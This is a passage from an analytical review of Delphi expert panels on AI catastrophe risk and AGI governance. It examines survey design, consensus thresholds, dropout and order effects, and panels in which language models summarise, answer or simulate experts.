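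The panel kept at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe for all 24 risks. The scale may partly explain this, because people who divide probability among listed categories tend to spread it too evenly. A panelist with no idea might put 20 percent on each of the five levels. One panelist wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, but still kept a small probability for it. Organisers could test this by giving a random half of a panel a scale that splits "catastrophic" into two levels. If that half put more probability on the two levels combined than the other half put on the single level, part of the result would come from the scale.

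The 24 risks also include the welfare of AI systems, which the organisers left out of their figures because the ratings were hard to interpret. The scale had no category for harm to an AI system, so panelists had to adapt the one for human rights. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, but argue that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. They cite US dam safety guidelines, which focus mainly on loss of life. The comparison would be fairer if the panel had estimated deaths separately from financial losses. Koessler and Schuett, who recommend Delphi to AI companies, also caution against taking its results at face value, because unprecedented events are especially hard to forecast.

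### Who joined the panel

The organisers invited 826 people, found through their own database and referrals from panelists, and 163 completed the survey. About 109 other panelists apparently came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These rules excluded people with only a casual interest, but probably also many experts on the economics of unemployment who know little about AI.

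Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be unusually worried about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. So a panel of risk specialists would give higher probabilities of catastrophe than AI researchers in general, though the survey can't show which group is right.

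Panelists rated severity only for the risks they said they knew. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. This made the risks harder to rank, and the panelists who rated each risk may have been those most concerned about it.

Saeri and colleagues report panelists' regions, genders, employers and areas of expertise. About 45 percent of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues don't report how many were engineers, economists or lawyers, and they give no results by discipline. A panelist who claims expertise in unemployment might be a labour economist or a computer scientist who has written about automation.

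The paper has 188 authors, many of whom were panelists. The organisers kept individual answers anonymous but published most of the names, which answers Sackman's complaint that Delphi panelists avoid responsibility for what they say. The prospect of authorship may also have helped keep 79 percent of the panel for all three rounds. Authorship gives panelists a stake in how the paper is received, but no obvious reason to prefer high probabilities to low ones. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but, according to the authors, had no influence on data collection or analysis.

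### What happened between the rounds

In later rounds, panelists saw charts of the group's answers and the written reasons behind them, with summaries produced by a language model. They could also open the full list of comments to check whether a summary had left out an argument, which is an improvement on feedback that organisers have condensed. The organisers invited everyone to give reasons, so dissenters did not have to write more than the majority.

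Panelists got the questionnaire back with their previous answers already filled in. This saved a lot of time in such a long survey, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it. An unchanged rating could mean that a panelist had read the opposing arguments and rejected them, or had skipped the question. The pre-filled answers worked against conformity by making it easiest for panelists to repeat their own ratings rather than move toward the group's.

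Saeri and colleagues say that Delphi reduces conformity and helps to separate stable agreement from premature convergence. Readers would need the results of each round to check this for the study's own panel, but the paper and its supplement report only the final ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, about 21 percent in the final round, had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The supplement describes feedback on vulnerability in both later rounds but on severity only in the third, so panelists may have had only one chance to revise their probabilities in response to the group. The organisers have published their data, and other researchers could measure the changes if the files include each round.

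The published comments show that some panelists read one another's reasons. One raised their rating of governments' and regulators' responsibility for AI that works worse for some groups, arguing that only those bodies can set binding standards. Others were not persuaded, including one who thought users should bear more responsibility than developers for discrimination and dismissed the opposing case as "a mere hand-waving argument". The organisers selected these comments to illustrate the range of views, so we can't tell from them how often arguments changed panelists' minds.

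The effect of dropout is also hard to assess, because the paper doesn't compare the answers of the 58 people who did not finish all three rounds with those of the people who stayed. The sample sizes it gives for the risks match the number of people, out of all 272, who claimed expertise, so the results may include the last answers of those who left. If they do, dropout could not have created agreement by removing dissenters.

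### Where the panel disagreed

Each answer on severity was a spread of probabilities, so the organisers set no consensus criterion for it. The figures for catastrophe are therefore averages rather than points of agreement. Saeri and colleagues report that most panelists expected substantial harm but differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. Panelists disagreed more about subjects without historical precedents, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some expected that by 2030 AI systems would be able to carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure, while others denied that such systems have goals of their own.

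Panelists also rated seven groups, including developers, users and governments, on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Panelists generally rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as the most responsible.

For these ratings, the methods section defines consensus as at least 90 percent of answers within one point of the median and more than 60 percent on the median itself. The supplement gives 50 percent instead of 60. The captions of figures that mark consensus give only the 90 percent rule, so readers can't be sure which definition the marks follow. If 55 percent of the panel chose the median and everyone else was one point away, the rating would count as consensus under the captions and the supplement but not under the methods section.

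Panelists agreed much more often at the ends of the scale than in the middle. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This is partly because a panel split between low and high ratings also has a median in the middle.

The panel agreed even less about what worried it most. All 272 panelists could choose three of the 24 risks, whether or not they claimed expertise in them. Weapons and cyberattacks were the top concern, chosen by 26.8 percent of panelists, and 23.5 percent chose power centralisation. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in severity. Panelists may worry about harms that the severity scale doesn't measure, or rate risks outside their own field differently from the specialists.

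Saeri and colleagues consider disputes about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which harms. They consider disputes about responsibility largely normative, because they depend on values. For example, more data on discrimination wouldn't settle how much of the blame belongs to companies that supply computing power and data. One panelist argued that these companies couldn't be held responsible for discrimination without giving up users' privacy. Another thought them highly responsible, because they decide which models and bias-detection tools customers can get and at what price.

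This distinction meets a need that Sarma and colleagues identify. They argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, and that this matters more than consensus. But some of the dispute about responsibility may come from the question itself. The organisers defined responsibility as a combination of duty, ability to act and causal influence, then asked for a single rating. Two panelists could agree that a supplier has great influence but little duty, yet give it a 2 and a 4 because they weighed the parts differently. Asking for three separate ratings would have revealed this but made the survey longer.

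Saeri and colleagues think Delphi exposes such disputes rather than resolving them. They suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ. Their own study reveals less than it could have because it doesn't show who disagreed with whom. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), did break down its answers by group. Two groups with a theoretical interest in AI put the chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to existential catastrophe at 18 and 24 percent, while two groups that were more technical put it at 6 and 8 percent. Saeri's panel may be divided in a similar way, but it may not be, since Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

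### The gap with the persuasion tournament

Other experts have given much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Like a Delphi study, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people to revise their forecasts after exchanging views, but its participants debated in teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about half of the 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists in the risks. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups of their own type. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for another debate and another set of forecasts. They also offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

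Saeri and colleagues report that the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent in earlier forecasting tournaments, including the persuasion tournament. Their own panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone is more than 60 times the top of that range. But the persuasion tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's threshold was one million deaths or any of several other harms.

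As a rough estimate, if the chance of a disaster killing more than x people is proportional to x^(−α), then raising the threshold from one million to 800 million deaths divides that chance by 800^α. A larger α means that the chance falls faster as the death toll rises.

| α | Chance of more than 1 million deaths (%) | Implied chance of more than 800 million deaths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.5 | 2.9 |
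| 0.6 | 21.5 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 21.5 | 0.03 |

If α is between about 0.6 and 1.15, the different thresholds explain the whole gap, and the two sets of experts might not disagree. But nobody knows α for AI. If a system capable of killing a million people could usually go on to kill most of humanity, α would be small and a real disagreement would remain. The calculation also treats the panel's whole 21.5 percent as a forecast of deaths, although some panelists may have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

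The tournament and Saeri's panel also differed in their dates and participants. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and three years of rapid progress might have raised anyone's estimates. Saeri's panel consisted of specialists, who often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the specialists may be less well calibrated, but superforecasters have also made large errors about AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting exercise from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the other forecasters did. This is a reason to doubt superforecasters' predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, but it is weak evidence about how likely those systems are to kill people.

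Saeri and colleagues also report that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak check, because any estimate of about 2 percent or more is within a factor of ten of 21.5 percent.

Sarma and colleagues report that the tournament's superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate, so more discussion might not close any remaining gap. To measure the gap, organisers could ask both groups for the probability that AI will kill more than one million, ten million and 800 million people by a fixed date, then compare the groups' medians at each threshold before and after feedback.

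## Delphi studies of how to govern AI and AGI

Organisers can use a Delphi on AI governance to find out which proposals experts favour, what they object to, and whether exchanging arguments changes their minds. They can't score the answers as they can score a forecast, because no later event will show whether the panel chose the right agency or law for AI. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes a real-time Delphi with participants from 65 countries. Ojanen and colleagues ran a much smaller policy Delphi with European experts.

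### How a real-time Delphi works

*RT Delphi* (2006), by Gordon and Pease, replaced the rounds of a Delphi study with a single online questionnaire. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work because it wanted to collect judgments faster in tactical situations. Theodore Gordon had earlier co-written RAND's 1964 forecasts.

A panelist logs in and answers a question, such as how likely it is that a treaty will exist by 2035. The software then shows the median and interquartile range of the answers so far, and often the number of people who have answered. The panelist can also read the reasons other panelists have written. If the panelist's answer is far from the group's, the software flags the question and prompts the panelist for a reason. The panelist can then change the answer, add an argument or leave everything as it is, and the software updates the figures for everyone else.

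Panelists can return as often as they like until the organisers close the questionnaire. Each time, they see their earlier answers beside the group's latest ones. A small group with laptops in one room might finish in 20 minutes, while a worldwide panel might take weeks.

The flag repeats the old rule that only people far from the median have to explain themselves. But the organisers no longer condense the reasons before the panel sees them, so they can't drop an argument because they don't understand it. As a result, panelists have to read through unsorted comments. *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (Steiner, 2026), by one of the developers of the Durvey platform, explains that panelists may be able to "like" one another's comments, which makes the most popular arguments easy to find. Likes save reading time, but they also show a panelist which arguments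 the majority already accepts.

Steiner thinks real-time Delphi works best for ratings, probabilities and rankings, which software can summarise instantly. Researchers usually interpret the comments later. This is a drawback for questions about governance, where the arguments may matter more than the numbers.

### Early answers and late ones

The first expert to log in sees no group answer, while the fiftieth sees a summary of 49 answers. Steiner acknowledges that each expert therefore responds to slightly different data. If early answers influence later ones, the result will depend partly on who logged in first.

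Suppose again that three engineers expect a technology in 10 years and three economists expect it in 40. Each first gives that answer, then sees the mean of the answers recorded so far and moves halfway towards it.

| Order | Engineers' final answers | Economists' final answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers log in first | 10, 10, 10 | 25, 26.9, 28.2 | 18.3 |
| Economists log in first | 25, 23.1, 21.8 | 40, 40, 40 | 31.7 |
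| Everyone answers before anyone sees the mean | 17.5, 17.5, 17.5 | 32.5, 32.5, 32.5 | 25 |

The order in which panelists arrive changes the forecast by 13 years, although their private opinions are the same in all three cases. Later visits may not correct this, because the mean stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it.

Organisers can reduce the problem by hiding the group's answers until enough people have responded, an option that Durvey offers. On a mixed panel, a minimum number of answers may not be enough, because if the organisers invite engineers a week before economists, the first 20 answers may all come from engineers. It is safer to wait for several answers from each discipline. The software should also store every panelist's first answer and when it was given, so that analysts can check whether people who logged in late differed from earlier panelists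 before they saw the group's answers.

If the software shows panelists the group's figures before they give their first answers, only the first person to respond answers independently. Organisers then have no statistical group to compare with the final answers.

### Tests against the round-based form

*Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) describes one of the first applications of the roundless approach, a Millennium Project study for a set of energy scenarios. Gordon found the information as rich as that from the slower conventional method. However, he was assessing his own technique, and rich information is not necessarily accurate.

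Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared data from real-time and conventional Delphi studies. They looked for effects from the initial conditions, the feedback and the changed form of iteration. They found no significant differences and concluded that the real-time procedure did not affect the final results. They also reported that it reduced dropout.

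These results are reassuring about order effects, but small samples can miss a real difference, and Gnatzy and colleagues were testing their own new technique.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, divided 222 people between a real-time Delphi and a three-round one. Both groups judged which outcomes researchers should measure when testing treatments for a brain disorder in newborns. In the real-time group, 83 percent completed the survey, compared with 54 percent in the three-round group. *COHESION*, which reports the medical results, says the real-time survey took 14 weeks, including recruitment, and the three-round survey took 20.

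The two groups gave different priority to 26 of the 92 outcomes, but two groups using the same method would also have disagreed on some. For example, if an outcome needs 70 percent support and 75 percent of all possible participants support it, two random groups of 100 would reach opposite decisions on it nearly a fifth of the time. The researchers would have needed a second three-round group to find out how many of the 26 differences came from the method.

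People in the real-time group also revised their ratings less. This may be the most important result for anyone who chooses the format so that panelists will learn from one another. A panelist who logs in once and never returns has taken an ordinary survey that also showed other people's answers. Higher completion doesn't make up for this if panelists who complete the survey reconsider their answers less.

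### The Millennium Project's study of AGI

The Millennium Project is an international network of futures researchers. In the first phase of its work on AGI, it put 22 questions to 55 experts from the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, Britain and Canada, hoping to get all the issues "on the table". It does not report giving the experts feedback or having them revise their answers, so this phase was a consultation rather than a Delphi study.

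The organisers used the material to write the questionnaire for the second phase, a real-time Delphi open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The questionnaire defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code, and act autonomously to solve new problems about as well as people can, or better. Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 answered at least one question.

Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI, in six lists. The report gives the percentage who rated each one 9 or 10, where 10 was the top score. It doesn't give the bottom of the scale or say what the numbers stood for. These were the highest and lowest results:

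| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| An AGI can't disable the off-switch that people control, or prevent human intervention | 75 |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74 |
| Unauthorised people and machines can't operate or change an AGI | 73 |
| An AGI has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29 |
| Software embedded in every AGI allows continuous auditing | 29 |
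| A UN agency learns from how inspectors verify treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 28 |

Twenty-two of the 41 requirements got a 9 or 10 from at least half of the raters, and some of the others fell far short of that. Yet the report's summary of recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users includes the three lowest-rated requirements without their percentages. Someone who reads only the summary would think they had as much support as the requirement that an AGI identify itself as AI.

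Like any measure of percentage agreement, these figures don't show whether the other raters were mildly in favour or strongly opposed.

The report also doesn't give the number of people who rated each requirement. It counts 2,109 answers in total, including comments, of which 920 were ratings of the governance models. If the remaining 1,189 include a separate answer for each requirement a person rated, the average requirement had at most 29 ratings. If the organisers counted each completed list as one answer, the average could be almost 200, which would make the percentages far more precise.

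### Five models of governance

Participants also judged how effective five models of global governance would be, from "very high" to "very low". For these questions the report gives full counts:

| Model | Answers | High or very high (%) | 50/50 (%) | Low or very low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 179 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
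| A UN AGI agency, with some functions at other UN and trade bodies | 184 | 46 | 29 | 24 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 180 | 42 | 23 | 36 |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41 | 33 | 26 |

Only the first model won a majority, with 90 favourable answers to 89 others. An AGI that nobody owns and that emerges from the work of many developers would be hard to reconcile with restricting the best chips to a few supervised centres, yet the two models received similar support. The chip centres met the most opposition, which readers can see only because the organisers published the full distribution of answers.

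The Millennium Project concludes that most of the panel agreed AGI governance must be both global and national, with many kinds of organisation taking part. None of the rated questions covered this, so nobody can check the conclusion against a count, though it may be a fair reading of the comments.

### What ratings of a ready-made list can show

Four of the six lists were about what a UN AGI agency should do or require. Participants who opposed a UN agency could leave these questions blank, rate every item low or object in a comment, but they could not vote for an alternative. Later in the questionnaire, fewer than half the participants expected a UN-led system to be highly effective, so many had probably been specifying the duties of an agency they had doubts about.

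Rating each requirement separately also let participants give 10 to strict audits, open competition and light bureaucracy without saying which they would sacrifice for the others. One participant admitted giving 10 to monitoring early signs of superintelligence mostly because a high score would make an informed discussion more likely. Another item on the last list was "Others", and 31 percent of raters gave it 9 or 10, a larger share than for three of the actual requirements. They may have had their own proposals in mind, but the score doesn't show what they approved of.

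The participants distinguished between the requirements, since people who approve of everything would not produce results ranging from 28 to 75 percent, so the order within a list is informative. A result such as 57 percent is much less informative on its own, because it depends on how many people felt comfortable using the top two points of the scale. Organisers could make people choose by giving them 100 points to divide among the requirements, or by including opposed proposals such as "No international body should license AGI".

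In their comments, some participants thought that an automatic off-switch could cause damage when it worked, go off by mistake or give attackers a target. One praised a compulsory log of how people use an AGI, comparing it with an aircraft's flight recorder, while another thought it would invite violations of privacy. Several doubted that anyone could enforce a licence, because AGI, unlike weapons, gives inspectors nothing physical to inspect. One pointed out that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which 60 percent had rated 9 or 10, are a fictional device whose failures Asimov made fun of.

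Some participants clearly read what others had written. After one warned that superintelligence might emerge by stealth, the next commenter agreed and argued that this was the reason to look for early indicators. But the report doesn't include how many participants returned, how many changed a rating or how the ratings moved, so we can't tell from it whether the arguments persuaded anyone.

About 39 percent of the participants were from Europe, 22 percent from North America, 19 percent from Latin America and 17 percent from Asia, but only 3 percent were from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76 percent were men. The organisers recruited participants through the network's national groups and other contacts. The published list of names includes AI researchers, consultants, futurists, lawyers, former officials and science fiction authors, as well as Gordon and Jerome Glenn, who both represented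 the Millennium Project. The report has no breakdown by profession and no ratings of expertise, so readers can't compare AI researchers with lawyers.

The organisers' aims explain many of their choices. They wanted diplomats, politicians, lawyers and ethicists to take part as well as AGI experts, because a system of governance needs all of them. They also thought people who signed in only to read the list would learn from it. In its general case for the method, the Millennium Project argues that several rounds of questionnaires can take months, whereas an open one lets people revise their answers whenever they want. The next phase was to be a set of scenarios, for which a good unusual idea may be more useful than a precise percentage.

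The list has stayed relevant longer than most survey results because Glenn returned to the subject in a 2025 book and as chair of a UN panel. It is a useful catalogue for that work, but anyone who cites it as evidence of expert agreement should give the percentage for each requirement and say who wrote the list.

### A policy Delphi on European regulation

Ojanen and colleagues tested their questions on experts at a workshop in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. The first questionnaire received 22 responses and the second 19.

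| Group | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 5 | 5 |
| Academics | 8 | 6 |
| NGOs and think tanks | 7 | 7 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 |

Of the 29 people who took part, only 12 answered both rounds. Ojanen and colleagues deliberately let new people join because a policy Delphi is meant to collect as many viewpoints as possible. Organisers of a conventional Delphi would treat the same turnover as heavy dropout followed by the recruitment of people from outside the panel.

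They also departed from usual practice by not returning the first results in full. The second questionnaire mentioned some general findings and asked new, more concrete questions. They explain that the first answers contained a lot of text, that they wanted to examine specific policies, and that newcomers could not sensibly have refined answers they had never given. The design let them cover much more ground than repeating the same questions would have.

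Nobody answered the same question twice, so the study can't show whether anyone learned, conformed or held out, and it resembles two linked surveys more than a Delphi study. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between returning and new respondents, but with 12 people in one group and seven in the other, they could have detected only a very large one. The AI risk panel, by contrast, put its questions to the same people again.

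### The consensus on enforcement

The clearest result was about how to keep the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, effective as the technology changes. The panel rated six factors from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Resources for enforcement authorities came first, with a mean of 4.44, followed by regular updates to the rules at 3.94. A definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology scored 3.61. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test systems under supervision before they have to comply fully, came last at 3.39.

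Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the law's future depends more on enforcement than on its technical details or scope, which challenges the EU's emphasis on neutral wording and sandboxes. The panelists' comments support this conclusion. Several complained of weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and one wrote that regulation "will not solve anything on its own".

Fifteen of 18 panelists rated enforcement resources 4 or 5, which is above the study's 80 percent threshold for high consensus. If one of them had given a lower rating than 4, the consensus would have been medium. More importantly, the question didn't mention what the resources would cost, and few specialists in a law would say that resources for enforcing it are unimportant. The panel also wanted European computing centres, and it might have answered differently if more money for inspectors had meant less for those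 centres.

Five of the 19 people who answered the second questionnaire worked for EU institutions, and one worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues argue that this imbalance matters less for enforcement because companies also want legal certainty. That is plausible, but companies that expect to lose from strict enforcement may prefer some uncertainty. The imbalance is a bigger problem for the panel's firm rejection of industry self-regulation, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

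Their definition of consensus is also generous. They add up the two neighbouring answers with the most support, even if one of them is neutral. When asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models in the next few years, 41 percent of the panel said this was unlikely and 41 percent were neutral. They count this combined 82 percent as high consensus, though half of it is neutral answers.

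The study shows how much the form of a question can matter. On average, the panel rated new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance 4.14 out of 5 for desirability. But when the same questionnaire asked panelists to rank five priorities, citizen participation came last. The mean ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, and random ranking would give each priority an expected mean of 3, so the panel had almost no collective order of preference. Some panelists said ranking was hard because they valued many options equally, and the organisers dropped the ranking question from the second questionnaire.

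The two studies also treated the UN differently. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, participants rated the importance of five forums for global cooperation. Broad cooperation through the UN had the lowest mean, 2.79, and technical standards had the highest, 3.63. The Millennium Project's participants spent much of their questionnaire designing a UN agency but could not rate it against a standards body. They were mostly not European and might have disagreed with Ojanen's panel.

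### Desirable policies that seem improbable

In the first questionnaire, panelists judged eight statements for both probability and desirability, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Mean probability | Mean desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 |
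| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation drives companies and skilled workers away | 2.64 | 1.86 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the two columns a "desirability-probability gap". They think the pace of AI development and the idea of a race between countries make good policies look unrealistic. Four-fifths of the panel thought it likely that governments would fall behind.

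The evidence for a general gap between desirability and probability is weaker. The two scales measure different things, so a desirability of 4 can't be compared point for point with a probability of 3. The panel also rated most of the desirable policies as close to neutral in probability rather than improbable. Across the eight statements, the mean ratings have a correlation of −0.41, but this becomes +0.59 without the last statement, so the negative correlation is weak evidence that people expected less of what they wanted.

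The study is valuable mainly for its written answers, which revealed differences that an average of the ratings would have hidden. Panelists gave similar numerical ratings of the risks of AI, but some were worried about harms that are already visible or close, such as disinformation and the power of a few companies, while others feared that advanced systems would threaten humanity's survival.

Turoff designed the policy Delphi for this kind of disagreement, and a fuller second questionnaire could have explored it. The organisers might have sent everyone a page stating each side's position in its own words, then asked which of the other side's claims they accepted and what evidence would change their minds. They could also have repeated the original risk question to see whether the exchange changed anyone's answer.

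## Panels in which language models take part

Ojanen and colleagues found that human panels can be hard to recruit. They are also slow. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, as Lorenz and Fritz note in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Some organisers therefore give part of the work to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can summarise the panelists' reasons, answer the questionnaire alongside them, or play every member of the panel.

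### Models that summarise reasons

Panelists in the 2025 study of AI risks could check a language model's summaries against the original comments, a sensible safeguard. Sarma and colleagues found that some of the drafts language models had written for their report confused distinct concepts, overstated how confident a source was, or cited papers that didn't exist.

Panelists would find it hard to notice an overstatement in Delphi feedback. If an economist writes that permits "might add ten years in some countries" and the model's summary reads "economists expect permits to add ten years", the engineers will probably give the argument too much weight. Organisers could measure this effect by giving a random half of a panel the model's summary and the other half the original comments, then comparing how much each half changes its estimates.

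### A model beside human experts

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same questionnaires as small panels of senior experts. An expert facilitator chose the public sources the model could use, collected written justifications from everyone, and compared the model's answers with the panels'.

| Trial | What the model's answers were compared with | Result |
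|---|---|---|
| Six published sets of expert conclusions on health | The published conclusions | Full match on 38 of 40 |
| Treatment of chronic insomnia | The majority view of six sleep experts | Same direction on 19 of 20 items |
| Strength and mixed training | The consensus of six coaches and academics | Different on 4 of 159 items |

The paper reports the first trial inconsistently, giving 84 percent agreement on 32 items in its discussion. The facilitator told Gemini to use only evidence from before each set of conclusions, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training. All six sets had appeared by 2024, so Gemini's training data may have included the answers. The insomnia questions came from one of these sets, and the paper's methods section allowed the model to use evidence up to February 2025, when the original panel's conclusions were already public.

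Speed and Metwally did not check any answer against patients' or athletes' results, so even a fair match would show only that the model agreed with experts. Their most useful finding is that Gemini justified its answers with published evidence and general principles, while the sleep experts also drew on experience and on what patients can manage in practice. Gemini endorsed one class of sleeping pills without qualification, based on short-term results, whereas the experts were cautious because long-term data were limited. On a mixed panel, such a model would resemble one more well-read academic and could not replace the practitioners.

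Organisers also have to decide whether the model gets a vote. If four of six experts accept a statement, agreement is 66.7 percent, just below the 67 percent that Speed and Metwally required for their weakest kind of consensus. If the model also accepts the statement and counts as a seventh panelist, agreement rises to 71 percent without any expert changing an answer.

The trials on training had only one round, so they can't show whether a model's answers change experts' minds. They also had no comparison panel without the model. In the strength study, 94 of the 159 items counted as "conditional consensus", meaning that the experts' ratings varied but the facilitator judged that their justifications agreed on when the advice applied. This can be a fair reading, since one coach may approve of training to exhaustion with experienced lifters in mind while another rejects it for beginners. But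 the same facilitator had also chosen the sources and coded the justifications. An independent reading by a second person would have shown how many of the 94 agreements were clear.

### Panels made up only of models

In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (February 2025), five or 15 simulated experts discussed the future of generative AI over five rounds. Each was randomly assigned a nationality, education and field of experience. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that many newer ones have since overtaken, played both the experts and the organiser, who turned their answers into new questions. A paper on AI safety from the same month also used GPT-4o-mini.

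The researchers ran the study 12 times. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in every run, economic inequality in 11, and sustainability in three. The discussion always opened with inequality or geopolitics, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this came from their first questions or from the model. The forecasts included "AI embassies" and a marketplace for AI modules, but most had no dates or probabilities, so nobody could score them. The researchers based each new set of questions on the mean answers rather than the most disputed ones, so a disagreement between simulated engineers and lawyers would have received no special attention.

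In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wanted numerical probabilities to show readers how far to trust each part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They gave 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst, to 50 simulated experts. Each expert saw the individual answers and summary statistics from earlier rounds. The study stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation fell below ten percentage points.

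| | *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* | Barrett and colleagues | Lorenz and Fritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and three open models |
| Simulated experts per panel | 5 or 15 | 50, in 40 roles | 5 |
| Rounds | 5 | Up to 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Change in spread between rounds | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Check against known answers | None | 100 resolved questions | Scores on three benchmarks |

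Barrett and colleagues tested their panel on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the website's users. But calibration alone is a weak test, because if 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who answers 40 percent every time is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events will happen. Barrett and colleagues also did not compare the panel with a single answer from GPT-4o-mini, or the panel's last round with its first, so the test can't show that the roles or the feedback helped.

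The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds. Dalkey's theory of holdouts might justify this for human panels, since people who keep their answers may know more. But all 50 simulated experts had the same model's knowledge, so a steady answer could not be a sign that one knew more than the others.

The researchers then had the panel judge eight doubts about a safety case on cyberattacks, and it gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent. Over ten repetitions, the results for each doubt had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points, which the researchers considered a benefit of the method. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but a model with a 30-point bias would repeat it in every run. Even this small variation is too large for some uses, because by the researchers' calculation, an argument with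 seven independent parts needs 99.3 percent confidence in each part to reach 95 percent overall.

Khan and Prithula (2025) propose a panel made up only of language models to set the relative weights of risks and policies when no data or correct answers exist. Agreement would then be the main visible sign of success, but copies of one model can easily agree.

### How much information fifty roles contain

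In the error formula, the gain from adding panelists depends on ρ, the correlation between their errors. Leaving aside any bias they all share, a panel of n is equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent answers. A role prompt may change a model's vocabulary and emphasis without changing what it learned in training, so ρ could be very high.

Lorenz and Fritz report figures that allow a rough estimate of ρ. They repeated a study, led by Barrett, in which human experts judged how much AI would help ransomware gangs. In the first round, answers from different roles on the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart, while answers from the same role on different models were 4.8 points apart. Suppose each answer's error is the sum of two independent parts, one from the model and one from the role and chance. Two answers from the same model differ only in the second part, while answers from different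 models differ in both. A difference twice as large implies four times the variance, so the model accounts for three-quarters of the variance and ρ is about 0.75.

| Panel | Number of independent answers it is worth |
|---|---|
| One model, one role | 1 |
| One model, five roles | 1.25 |
| One model, 50 roles | 1.3 |
| Five models, one role each | 5 |
| Five models, ten roles each | 6.5 |

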